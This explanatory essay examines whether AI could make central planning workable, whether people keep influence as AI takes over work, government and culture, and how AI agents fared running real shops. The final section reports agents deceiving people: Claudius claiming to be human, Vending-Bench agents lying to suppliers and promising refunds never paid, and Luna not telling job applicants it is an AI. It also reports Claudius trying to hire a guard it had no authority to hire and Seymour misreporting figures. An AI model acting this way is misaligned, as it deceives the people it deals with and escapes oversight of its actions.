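The remaining claim is that people have reasons to misreport what they know. Suppose the manager of the bakery with two kinds of loaf has 150 minutes of oven time but reports 130, so that a breakdown won't make her miss her target. The planner's program will then set her output at 70 white loaves and 30 rye, worth 330 instead of 350. The arithmetic is correct and the shadow prices are the same as before, so the planner can't tell from the calculation that she lied. Soviet planners gave managers a reason to waste resources as well as to hide them. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes in a foreword to Mises's essay that planners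 set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so it earned more by spending more.

Hayek's 1945 essay is mainly about dispersed knowledge that goes out of date quickly, while his reply to Lange is largely about misreporting. An objection that works against one of these arguments may not work against the other.

### Why AI might leave the problem unsolved

Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that AI doesn't make central planning workable for either states or firms. His main reasons are that knowledge is tacit and that some of it doesn't exist until people act. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water. Asked without any context, you probably couldn't say. You would find out at an airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the fountain is free, or at a café after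 a five-mile walk on a hot day. If preferences form this way, no planner can record them beforehand.

Davidson also quotes Peter Boettke, an economist who has written with Rosolino Candela on whether "technosocialism" is feasible. Boettke distinguishes information, the stock of what people already know, from knowledge, the flow of new discoveries. Davidson says that AI is good at searching information, but that people produce knowledge by acting and judging for themselves.

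The sparkling water example gives Davidson's argument less support than it needs. What a walker will pay depends on the heat, her thirst and the other drinks available, and a system that had seen many similar days might predict it quite well. Davidson accepts that AI could forecast demand for cold drinks from the weather and past sales. A planner also needs only a rough estimate of how many cans the café will sell, which is easier than knowing what each walker would pay.

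New products are harder, because they have no past sales. Davidson argues that entrepreneurs look forward while AI looks back, since its training data all come from the past. He cites a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their pretraining data. But the models tested were much weaker than today's, and an entrepreneur's experience all comes from the past too. She learns whether her idea is any good by trying it, usually with her own or an investor's money. An AI could also try things out, but it would need customers who had their own money and were free to refuse, so it would have to keep a market in consumer goods, as Lange's scheme did.

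Davidson largely sets aside the problem of misreporting when machines make the decisions, because he thinks machines are not opportunistic. That view is hard to accept if thezvi is right that a recent model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. A bakery run by such a model might send the planner whatever figures earned the best score.

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu also argues against what he calls "AI socialism". He claims that markets create new information and that some knowledge cannot enter statistics, and concludes that even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge. But Hayek thought this knowledge could not enter statistics because statistics lump different things together, and a language model can read the driver's message about the damp sack exactly as he wrote it. Hayek's point about speed is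 stronger, because the driver still has to send the message and someone has to act on it in time.

Acemoglu's other objection is that even a planner that knew everything might use its knowledge to harm people. About five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s, and he argues that Stalin had all the information he needed and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better knowledge would have made such a planner more dangerous. Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information decentralised, since a few large companies are developing the leading AI models, and he thinks regulation may be needed to stop them from centralising it.

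### A model of headquarters and local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the best reply to Hayek in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They accept that central control fails when knowledge cannot be transferred, and ask what happens if AI makes it transferable. Their mathematical model has two local managers and a headquarters, as in a small chain of cafés.

The three parties first agree on who owns the shops and equipment. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they carry out production and divide the proceeds according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined. Managers can cooperate with each other only through headquarters.

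The three can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager joins last and adds to an otherwise complete chain. In one, she joins when only headquarters is there. In the other three, she joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. These cases have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Half of her reward therefore depends on what she can produce alone, which is nothing if headquarters owns her oven.

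Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort when she works with headquarters and one shop's equipment. If headquarters controls the equipment of both shops, it can coordinate them, and her effort is worth λ*v*. The coordination gain λ is at least 1. If she works alone with her own equipment, her effort is worth α*v*, where α, her local autonomy, is between 0 and 1. With *g* for the value of her effort when all three cooperate, her reward for the extra effort is:

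- if headquarters owns the equipment: *g*/3 + λ*v*/6
- if the managers own it: *g*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own reward for effort is always at least as large when it owns the equipment, so central ownership produces more whenever this condition holds. If a manager can achieve a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she can achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain is enough. Central ownership can still produce more below this threshold, for example if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.

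Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge to their model. An oven is useless without someone who knows the neighbourhood, and they first assume that only the local manager can have that knowledge. If headquarters owns both ovens but is working with only one manager, it can use only one oven, so it gets no coordination gain. Owning the ovens therefore doesn't change headquarters' incentives, but it leaves the managers unable to produce anything alone. Local ownership is then better, however large λ would otherwise have been. This is Hayek's conclusion, and it follows from the assumption that the knowledge can't be transferred.

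If AI can copy the knowledge, headquarters can own it together with the oven, and central ownership is again better if λ > 1 + 3α. The economists argue that AI can increasingly do this by digitising old records, learning skills from recordings of experts at work, and finding patterns that nobody knew. But if headquarters can easily pass its own knowledge to local managers, they may be able to run businesses that they couldn't run before.

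Headquarters also needs time to use what it receives. In a larger version of the model, there are *N* managers and headquarters can process information about only *K* of their shops. If the managers are alike, central ownership wins when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 managers and α = 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.20. λ then has to exceed 2.41 if headquarters can process 50 shops, 1.20 if AI lets it process all 100, and about 12 if it can process only 10.

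The thresholds rise this steeply partly because the model assumes that if headquarters owns a shop but has no time for it, the shop's manager gets nothing from working with headquarters alone, not even the ordinary value *v*. If these managers still got *v*, the same algebra would give a threshold of about 1.41 for 50 shops, so going from 50 to 100 would matter much less.

### Evidence from cookies and supermarkets

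Central control of shops began long before today's AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, which cookies to push, whether to call in more staff and when to give away free samples. The system based these instructions on forecasts of customer numbers. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

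Walmart began connecting its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, so managers there could see sales of individual products as they happened. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating orders for each shop and sharing the data with suppliers. Staff at headquarters decided what each shop would stock and how much of it. The system collected the sort of knowledge Hayek wrote about, such as surplus stock and local tastes, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a distant office can now know some of these things better than a local shopkeeper.

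Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite broader trends. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Other studies find that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. But a large company can still leave decisions to its branches, so these figures are weaker evidence than the two case studies, and most of them cover the years before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI become more centralised.

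The history of General Motors can support either side. In the early 1920s the company built a system for sending information from its divisions to headquarters, but during a downturn in 1924 its managers found they had no reliable figures on how many cars were selling. Its president, Alfred Sloan, made dealers report their sales and hired a firm to supply data on new car registrations. Davidson takes this as evidence that firms cannot plan without information from outside markets. But Sloan solved the problem by collecting better data at headquarters, which is what an AI planner would try to do.

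Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer several counterarguments of their own. People are still better than machines at some physical tasks and at reading faces. Rare situations leave few examples for a machine to learn from, and a customer with unusual tastes is hard to predict. Even an economy run entirely by AI might leave many decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel and no contract can anticipate everything. Local control may also work better in turbulent periods. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or coach. The economists expect most of the technical limits to shrink as AI improves, but the legal limits and people's preferences for human control depend on what societies decide.

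### From a chain of shops to a society

The Mrs. Fields system scheduled baking, but the company could ask a supplier what butter cost. Mises had already considered the comparison with large firms in 1920, when he wrote that a firm's departments can keep separate accounts because they can value their labour and materials at market prices. He said the same of state enterprises, which he compared to a socialist oasis in an economy where other people still traded. The later economist Murray Rothbard, whom Davidson discusses, concluded that this limits how large a firm can grow, because a firm that owned everything would have no outside market prices to use in valuing anything.

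Shadow prices weaken this argument too, because One Big Firm could calculate its own. But an ordinary firm can check its figures against prices that other people pay with their own money, while One Big Firm could check them only against its own reports. A planned country could still look at foreign prices, but a planner for the whole world would have no outside prices to use.

Competition also tests a firm's plans. If a café chain misjudges a neighbourhood, its customers can go to the café next door, but if a planner runs both, people who dislike the bread may keep buying it because there is nothing better. The success of Mrs. Fields and Walmart therefore shows that central control can work when customers can leave, but is a poor guide to how an organisation would behave if they couldn't. The two firms are also not a random sample, since chains that centralised badly are less likely to have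 grown large enough for economists to study.

The model also doesn't let managers deal with each other directly. This matters more for a society than for a chain of cafés, because direct dealing is most of what happens in a market. When one of Hayek's suppliers fails to deliver, another steps in without going through headquarters. Suppose the two managers could cooperate directly, and a manager's extra effort was then worth β*v*. Working through the six orders again gives the condition λ > 1 + 2α + β. With α = 0.2, the threshold is still 1.6 if the managers gain nothing by cooperating (β = 0.2), but it rises to 2.4 if they do as well together as either would with headquarters (β = 1). If they can get the whole coordination gain by trading (β = λ), no value of λ satisfies the condition, and central ownership could do better only if headquarters' own effort made up the difference.

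A planner for a whole society would also have to keep track of far more than 100 cafés. The threshold depends on the ratio of *N* to *K*, so the planner's capacity would have to grow as fast as the economy. The model uses the same λ for any number of shops, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption. A bakery may save a lot of waste by coordinating with its mill, but probably very little by coordinating with a hairdresser. Central control may therefore be worthwhile within a supply chain but not across a whole economy.

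The model addresses the claims that knowledge is dispersed and tacit by showing what changes if AI can collect and copy that knowledge. It addresses discovery and misreporting much less fully, because it assumes that the manager already has the local knowledge and that headquarters receives it complete and true. A real manager might leave out anything that would make her lose a bonus or her job.

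A planner could partly solve this problem by keeping shops where people spend money or labour certificates, as proposed by Lange and by Cottrell and Cockshott. Dora can easily say in a survey that she needs rye every day, but in a shop she has to give up something else to buy it. An AI planner could also use shops to test new kinds of bread. But if it decided that braided loaves weren't worth testing, nobody else could open a bakery and prove it wrong. Letting people open bakeries would bring back part of the market, along with owners who could keep what they learned to themselves.

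Knowledge that others need also gives people some power over those who want to direct them. Hayek wrote that a person's special knowledge can be used only if the decisions that depend on it are left to that person or made with their active cooperation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that when AI moves such knowledge to the centre, people may lose bargaining power and have less reason to learn skills.

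## Whether people keep their influence as AI takes over work, government and culture

AI could end up running most of society without anyone deciding that it should. A bakery might let an AI order the flour, then do the accounts, then choose the recipes, each time because the AI was cheaper or better than the person who did the job before. Mills, hospitals, tax offices and record labels could all do the same. People disagree about whether anyone outside a few companies and governments would then still have a say in what the work was for.

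### Services that do the work while people choose the goals

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people could keep making the decisions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI could do every task people do without any single system having broad goals of its own. He calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, usually with limited resources and in a limited time. His main example is translation. A translation system may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology to translate a text well, but its job ends when the translation is finished, and acquiring money or stopping people from switching it off would not help it translate better.

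A collection of such services could still learn to do new things, because one of the services would be making new services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides from the same year, describes AI research itself as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Suppose a chain of bakeries wants to waste less bread. One service interprets the request and asks whether bread given to charity counts as waste. Others propose designs, build a system and test it. The shops then get a version that does not change itself while it works. A monitoring service collects the results from every shop, and the development services use them to make the next version. Drexler expects competition to favour this arrangement, because computing that does not serve a system's task is wasteful and developers will try to remove it.

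He doesn't think human oversight would slow things down much. A design that isn't what the client wanted is a bad design, so finding out what the client wants is part of the job. AI could help by predicting what people would object to, and other AI systems could look for risks in each proposal.

Competition might still push leaders to hand over the big decisions. Drexler accepts that this will happen where speed is essential, as in missile defence and financial trading, but people can take years to choose a strategy, even one that includes very fast responses. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for a rapid counterstrike. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by making the final choice themselves. He expects them to keep that authority unless somebody more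 powerful removes them.

Choosing from a list of options may give a leader less control than Drexler suggests. If an AI considers ten thousand plans for a city's bread supply and shows the mayor three, it has already rejected the other 9,997. She could ask about those or get a second list from a rival system, but both take time. Drexler says a leader in a hurry could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". She would then have very little influence over what happened, even though she had the authority to decide. He also warns that a system can give people what they think they want and still do harm, as viral news and unhealthy food already do.

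AI has partly developed as Drexler described. Companies release language models in fixed versions and replace them later, and people still set the priorities in AI companies' own research. But companies also sell AI agents, and some customers want them for the open-ended help that he considers unnecessary. Someone who just wants more money would probably prefer one agent that looks for any way to earn it over a hundred services she has to combine herself. So even if bounded services could do all the work, people may not choose them.

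Drexler's argument about strategy also covers only "senior human decision makers". A bakery's owner might keep control of its AI while the former bakers lose whatever influence they had.

### Why the economy and the state serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, shop, strike and protest, and partly because institutions can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever been able to do without people.

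In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has held steady for over a century. People earn money by making things for one another and spend it on what they want, so companies have a reason to produce those things. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers want.

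Earlier machines didn't cause this because they took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other jobs. General AI could do those other jobs too. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If that is right, rising wages early on wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

They expect competition to drive the change. A company that checks every decision its AI makes may lose business to one that doesn't. Governments also tax and regulate human labour but impose few such costs on AI. If young people expect AI to do accounting, fewer will train as accountants, which gives companies another reason to use AI.

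People could get richer while losing influence. Suppose people's spending makes up 95% of an economy and grows by 3% a year, while AI-run companies' spending on projects that serve nobody makes up the other 5% and grows by 20% a year. After 20 years, people can buy about 80% more than before, but their share of spending has fallen to 47%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford food or housing, even though entertainment may be almost free.

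Governments also need workers to pay taxes, soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. These needs have given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

States that live on oil money show what can happen when a government needs its people less. Rulers who don't have to tax the population can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. If AI also replaced soldiers and police, the government would no longer depend on people who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing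 law means.

The oil states are the best historical evidence for this part of the argument, because their governments lost one of their reasons to listen to their people. They don't show that the result is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even the harshest oil state has also needed people to staff its offices and army, so nobody has seen how a government acts when it doesn't need its people at all.

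### What keeps culture tied to people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs and customs as well as art and media. They compare ideas to organisms that live on human hosts. Some spread because they help their hosts, as a good recipe does, and others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. But a belief that ruined everyone who held it usually died out with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AI systems could create, pass on and consume culture themselves, a belief could spread even if no human community that held it survived.

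Long before that, AI could weaken people's control over culture in ordinary ways. AI already suggests phrases to writers and makes songs and stories cheaply, often to suit one person's taste. Some people describe chatbots as close friends. If AI systems also choose what most people see, musicians and novelists may start making work that those systems will promote, much as they now tailor it to the recommendation algorithms on social media. Human culture could flourish and still be marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists in those cultures have better tools and larger audiences than before, but the cultures have little influence within the countries around them.

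Evidence that AI can compete with human artists is easier to find than evidence that people have lost control. Porter and Machery reported in 2024 that readers could not tell AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. This supports the claim that AI could produce much of what people read, but it doesn't show that people have lost their influence over culture, because the readers were still free to dislike the poems.

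The "Sydney" episode is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and manipulative. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. With a few lines of prompting, people could then get the same character out of Llama 3.1, another company's model. A pattern that machines reproduce easily had spread from one AI system to another. But people still mostly decided what spread. They shared the conversations because they found Sydney fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress the character.

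Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much "widely-consumed content" comes mainly from people and how much from AI. Consumption matters because a music service might receive a million AI-made songs that hardly anyone plays, and a count of uploads would then greatly overstate AI's influence. A count of plays would be better, but it wouldn't show whether listeners had looked for the songs or an algorithm had put them on.

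### How a loss in one area speeds losses in others

Governments might correct the economy, and public opinion might correct governments, but the influence they have on one another can also do damage. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking.

Suppose AI replaces a city's bakers, and the government supports them with a tax on AI companies. The payments replace the bakers' wages, but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The AI companies are now the main taxpayers, so the government has more reason to listen to them. The companies can also pay for media that portray human control as slow and old-fashioned. If the former bakers ask the government to regulate those media, it gains power over what they read, including what they read about the government. Giving voters more direct power would also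 be risky, because whatever had changed their minds would then have more influence over the government.

In this scenario, people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. To prevent this, Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing income from AI, and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary measures, since a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

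These connections could also protect people. Workers who still had votes could use them to get a share of the companies, and the income from those shares could pay for independent newspapers and election campaigns. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how each loss could cause the next but doesn't estimate how strong these effects are, so it is hard to say whether a small loss of influence would grow or whether people would reverse it.

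### Companies that trade only with one another

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) takes the economic part of this argument to its limit, using an imagined company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its boss wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the boss with software and robots, and each replacement is profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the company stops selling to car makers and instead sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company did this, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories that no person wanted.

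His simplest case has two companies, one that uses steel to make mining robots and one that uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to make and produces 15 tonnes before it wears out. Then 100 tonnes of steel make 10 robots, which produce 150 tonnes, which make 15 robots, which produce 225 tonnes. Output grows by half in each round without anyone buying anything for their own use. In Leontief's equation, output falls to zero if households want nothing, but the robot companies avoid this by putting everything they produce into further growth.

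Alexander himself raises the obvious objection that every company should ultimately serve some human want, because the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. He adds that ownership should also lead back to people, because a person had to invest in the first company. The owner of the robot company would have to let it keep all its steel and never take any profit, and it's hard to see why anyone would do that.

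He thinks it could still happen by accident. If there are a hundred companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each one is slightly off in serving the next, the mine could end up doing something very different from what people want. As a rough illustration, if each company preserved 99% of its customer's purpose, only 37% would be left after a hundred steps. Alexander mentions a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so traders could exploit tiny delays in the markets, and he isn't sure whose needs they would serve.

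He doesn't expect this future, partly because he thinks superintelligent AI would arrive and change everything before anyone could build a whole economy around it. His essay is most useful for pointing out that this future would require people to lose their role as owners as well as their jobs.

### Whether owners and leaders would stay in control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main published criticism of the idea that people will lose their influence to AI, argues that they would keep it. Wages may disappear, but people will still own the factories and data centres. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to the owners. If they earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over. AI systems could also invest people's money for them. The likely result is that a few people become extremely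 powerful, with AI working for them.

The critic makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of it, but people with money will decide what to buy. Those who spend their lives on addictive entertainment will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are doing well. The critic also argues that the few dozen people who lead the United States, China and the top AI companies would see the danger coming if they had truthful AI advisers, and would have every reason to make a deal. The critic, who describes the post as rough notes, guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is about ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered by AI that does what people intend.

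Owners may be less secure than this suggests. Property rights already depend on a government that enforces them, but a baker who loses her savings can go back to work, while someone who lives entirely on shares has nothing to fall back on. Early wealth also doesn't guarantee later power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Better investment advice might have helped them, which is roughly the critic's point about AI. The argument about culture takes people's tastes as given, but culture helps to form them.

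Leaders might also lose their power but keep their titles. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. Supporters of the disempowerment argument expect something similar if institutions build AI systems to serve the institution instead of its leader. But the British example suggests that leaders are more likely to fight over their power than to lose it gradually without noticing. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and his younger son, James II, lost the throne in a revolution.

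The criticism is a convincing answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is much less reassuring for most people, because someone with no wages, no shares and a government that doesn't need him has lost his influence whether power has gone to machines or to fifty shareholders. The critic accepts this and considers it a serious risk.

The critic also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether it would be depends on whose interests the AI serves and how well it understands them. If thezvi is right that one of the newest models has great trouble working out what its user wants, owners who stopped checking on such a system could lose influence even if no one took it from them. The critic also expects people to have time to respond because the process is gradual, but they would need to respond while their votes,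 money or work still gave them some power.

### AI as another way of summarising society

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, who made the thousand-year estimate for computing a plan, doubt that AI will replace institutions as completely as either side supposes. *AI as Social Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares language models with markets and bureaucracies. All three make a complicated society manageable by summarising it. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know about flour, and a tax file summarises a person's finances for the year. A language model summarises a huge amount of human writing and can produce new text from the summary. Someone who asks it how to bake rye bread is indirectly consulting thousands of people who have written about bread.

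Every such summary leaves things out, and the omissions can hurt some people and help others. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade required 90% sound kernels. One farmer brings a tonne with 98%, and the owner of the grain elevator, where farmers sold and stored their grain, pays him the top price. Another brings two tonnes with 86% and gets the lower price. The owner mixes all three tonnes, which gives exactly 90%, and sells everything as top grade. He has paid the first farmer nothing extra for his better grain, and he has paid the second a low price for grain that he sells at a high one. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

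Language models and similar systems lose information in a different way. Developers train them to do well on average, which can mean doing worse on rare cases. For example, 1,000 people might apply for a benefit, 950 of them in ordinary circumstances and 50 in unusual ones. One system might get 40 ordinary cases and 5 unusual ones wrong, a total of 45. Another might get 5 ordinary cases and 30 unusual ones wrong, a total of 35. The second is better on average, but it fails 60% of the unusual applicants, compared with 10% under the first. It may also give no sign that it can't handle a case, whereas a human official who meets a strange case can stop and ask what the rule is for. Farrell and Shalizi cite similar problems with using AI to summarise letters from the public. The AI is good at finding a complaint that a thousand people share but bad at noticing the one letter that describes a new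 problem.

The same reasoning applies to variety in culture. If a hundred bakers ask the same model for a new holiday loaf, each may get a better idea than she would have had alone, while the city ends up with fewer kinds of bread. Personalisation, however, can increase variety, since a model can write a different story for every reader. An experiment that measured only whether each story improved would miss a loss of variety. To detect that loss, researchers would have to compare the stories with one another and with stories by people who worked without AI. Another danger is choosing a poor measure of quality. Farrell and Shalizi mention the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's example, in which Netflix researchers try to train AI to make "good art" by maximising the hours people spend watching.

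They think bureaucracies will survive mainly because officials have to balance goals that can't be measured in the same unit. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration in the United States had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No calculation can settle such a choice until someone decides how much each goal matters, just as the bakery's planner had to supply the value of each loaf. Officials at every level make these choices, and they revise the goals and methods as they go.

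People inside an institution will also keep trying to use its summaries to their own advantage. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, so officials have learned to manipulate those statistics. If the leaders relied on a language model's reports instead, officials could change the documents it reads. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Accurate figures might not have saved them, as Acemoglu's example of Stalin suggests.

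Farrell and Shalizi guess that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect. Their examples support the claim that AI will create new errors and new disputes over who bears the consequences, but they are weaker evidence that people will keep the jobs. Human officials have no formula for weighing growth against relief either, and a government could let an AI choose the balance. The AI might choose badly, and people might object, but the problem itself doesn't require a person to choose.

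Both essays describe markets and bureaucracies as often indifferent to the people they affect. Kulveit and colleagues add that the harm has been limited so far because these institutions have needed people. The Chicago farmers couldn't easily explain what was wrong with the grades, but the elevator owners needed their grain. People whose work nobody needed could have just as much trouble explaining the harm, and would have less to bargain with.

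## What happened when AI systems ran shops, markets and public services

Since 2025, AI agents have run several small businesses with real money, and in one trial they bought and sold people's belongings for them. Nobody has let an AI system run an economy. In the shops, an agent chose what to stock and what to charge, while people carried boxes, served customers and made coffee.

### Anthropic's office shop

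In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran it. Its instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices, email suppliers and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Without Claudius knowing, people read its emails before they reached anyone outside. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge.

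The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, colleagues wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its biggest loss came from buying a large number of them and selling them for less than it had paid. Customers persuaded it to give out discount codes, and others used those discounts to negotiate lower prices for themselves. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

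Claudius's customers told it they wanted the cubes, and it ordered them. It also needed to work out whether the cubes were worth what they cost to supply, and it failed at that.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still had to ask a person before making a purchase. When a customer requested a new product, it was instructed to check the price and delivery time before replying. Prices rose and promised delivery times got longer, but the shop mostly stopped having money-losing weeks. By December 2025 it had branches in New York and London and a second machine in San Francisco.

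Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it turned down. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which, unlike discounts, cost the shop the whole price. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour's management.

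An AI inspector would be much cheaper than the bureaucracy Hayek expected. But Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it often failed to catch the mistakes it was meant to prevent. A third agent, Clothius, was more useful because it had a separate job, designing and ordering T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. It even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser engraver Andon Labs had bought.

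It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staff over the same few months. Employees also got tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, and a shop could have used them with the old model too.

Claudius remained easy to fool. An engineer asked it to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Seymour proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose and the engineer paying if it fell. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Employees also persuaded it that a colleague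 named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the people running the trial had to put Seymour back in charge.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the agents in their own newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

Anthropic thinks many of these failures come from training the models to be helpful, which makes them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Preference training rewards answers that people like, and customers usually like being given a free cube. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company's other agents also often put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit even with regular help from staff. An office can tolerate this, but an agent that allocated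 a city's bread in the same way would give the most bread to the people who argued with it longest.

The people in the office gained by manipulating the agent, but agents can also gain by deceiving people. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests how well a model runs a simulated vending business. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, which carries an Associated Press report, says that in a vending simulation Claude promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better deals. Anthropic warns that simulations can predict only so much about real businesses, so anyone using a high score on such a test would need to check what the agent did to earn it.

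### A shop with a lease and employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs began a much larger trial, signing a three-year lease on a shop in an expensive part of San Francisco and giving Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a company card. SFist (2026) reports that Luna's only instructions were to spend less than that amount and make a profit. Luna chose the products and set the prices. According to bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, it also found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review.

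Luna interviewed applicants and hired two clerks, but it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. One applicant told Luna he was sorry he couldn't see her face because her camera was off, and Luna replied that it had no face. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs is the clerks' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so people at the company sort out the wages if Luna cancels a shift. The company also obtained the permits. The clerks open the shop, fill the shelves and watch for thieves. They earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times.

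Accounts differ on how much Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores an order to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls it a decent manager and says it is flexible when staff need time off. Both accounts may be right, since Luna can choose every product in the shop and still depend on a clerk to know which of its instructions make sense.

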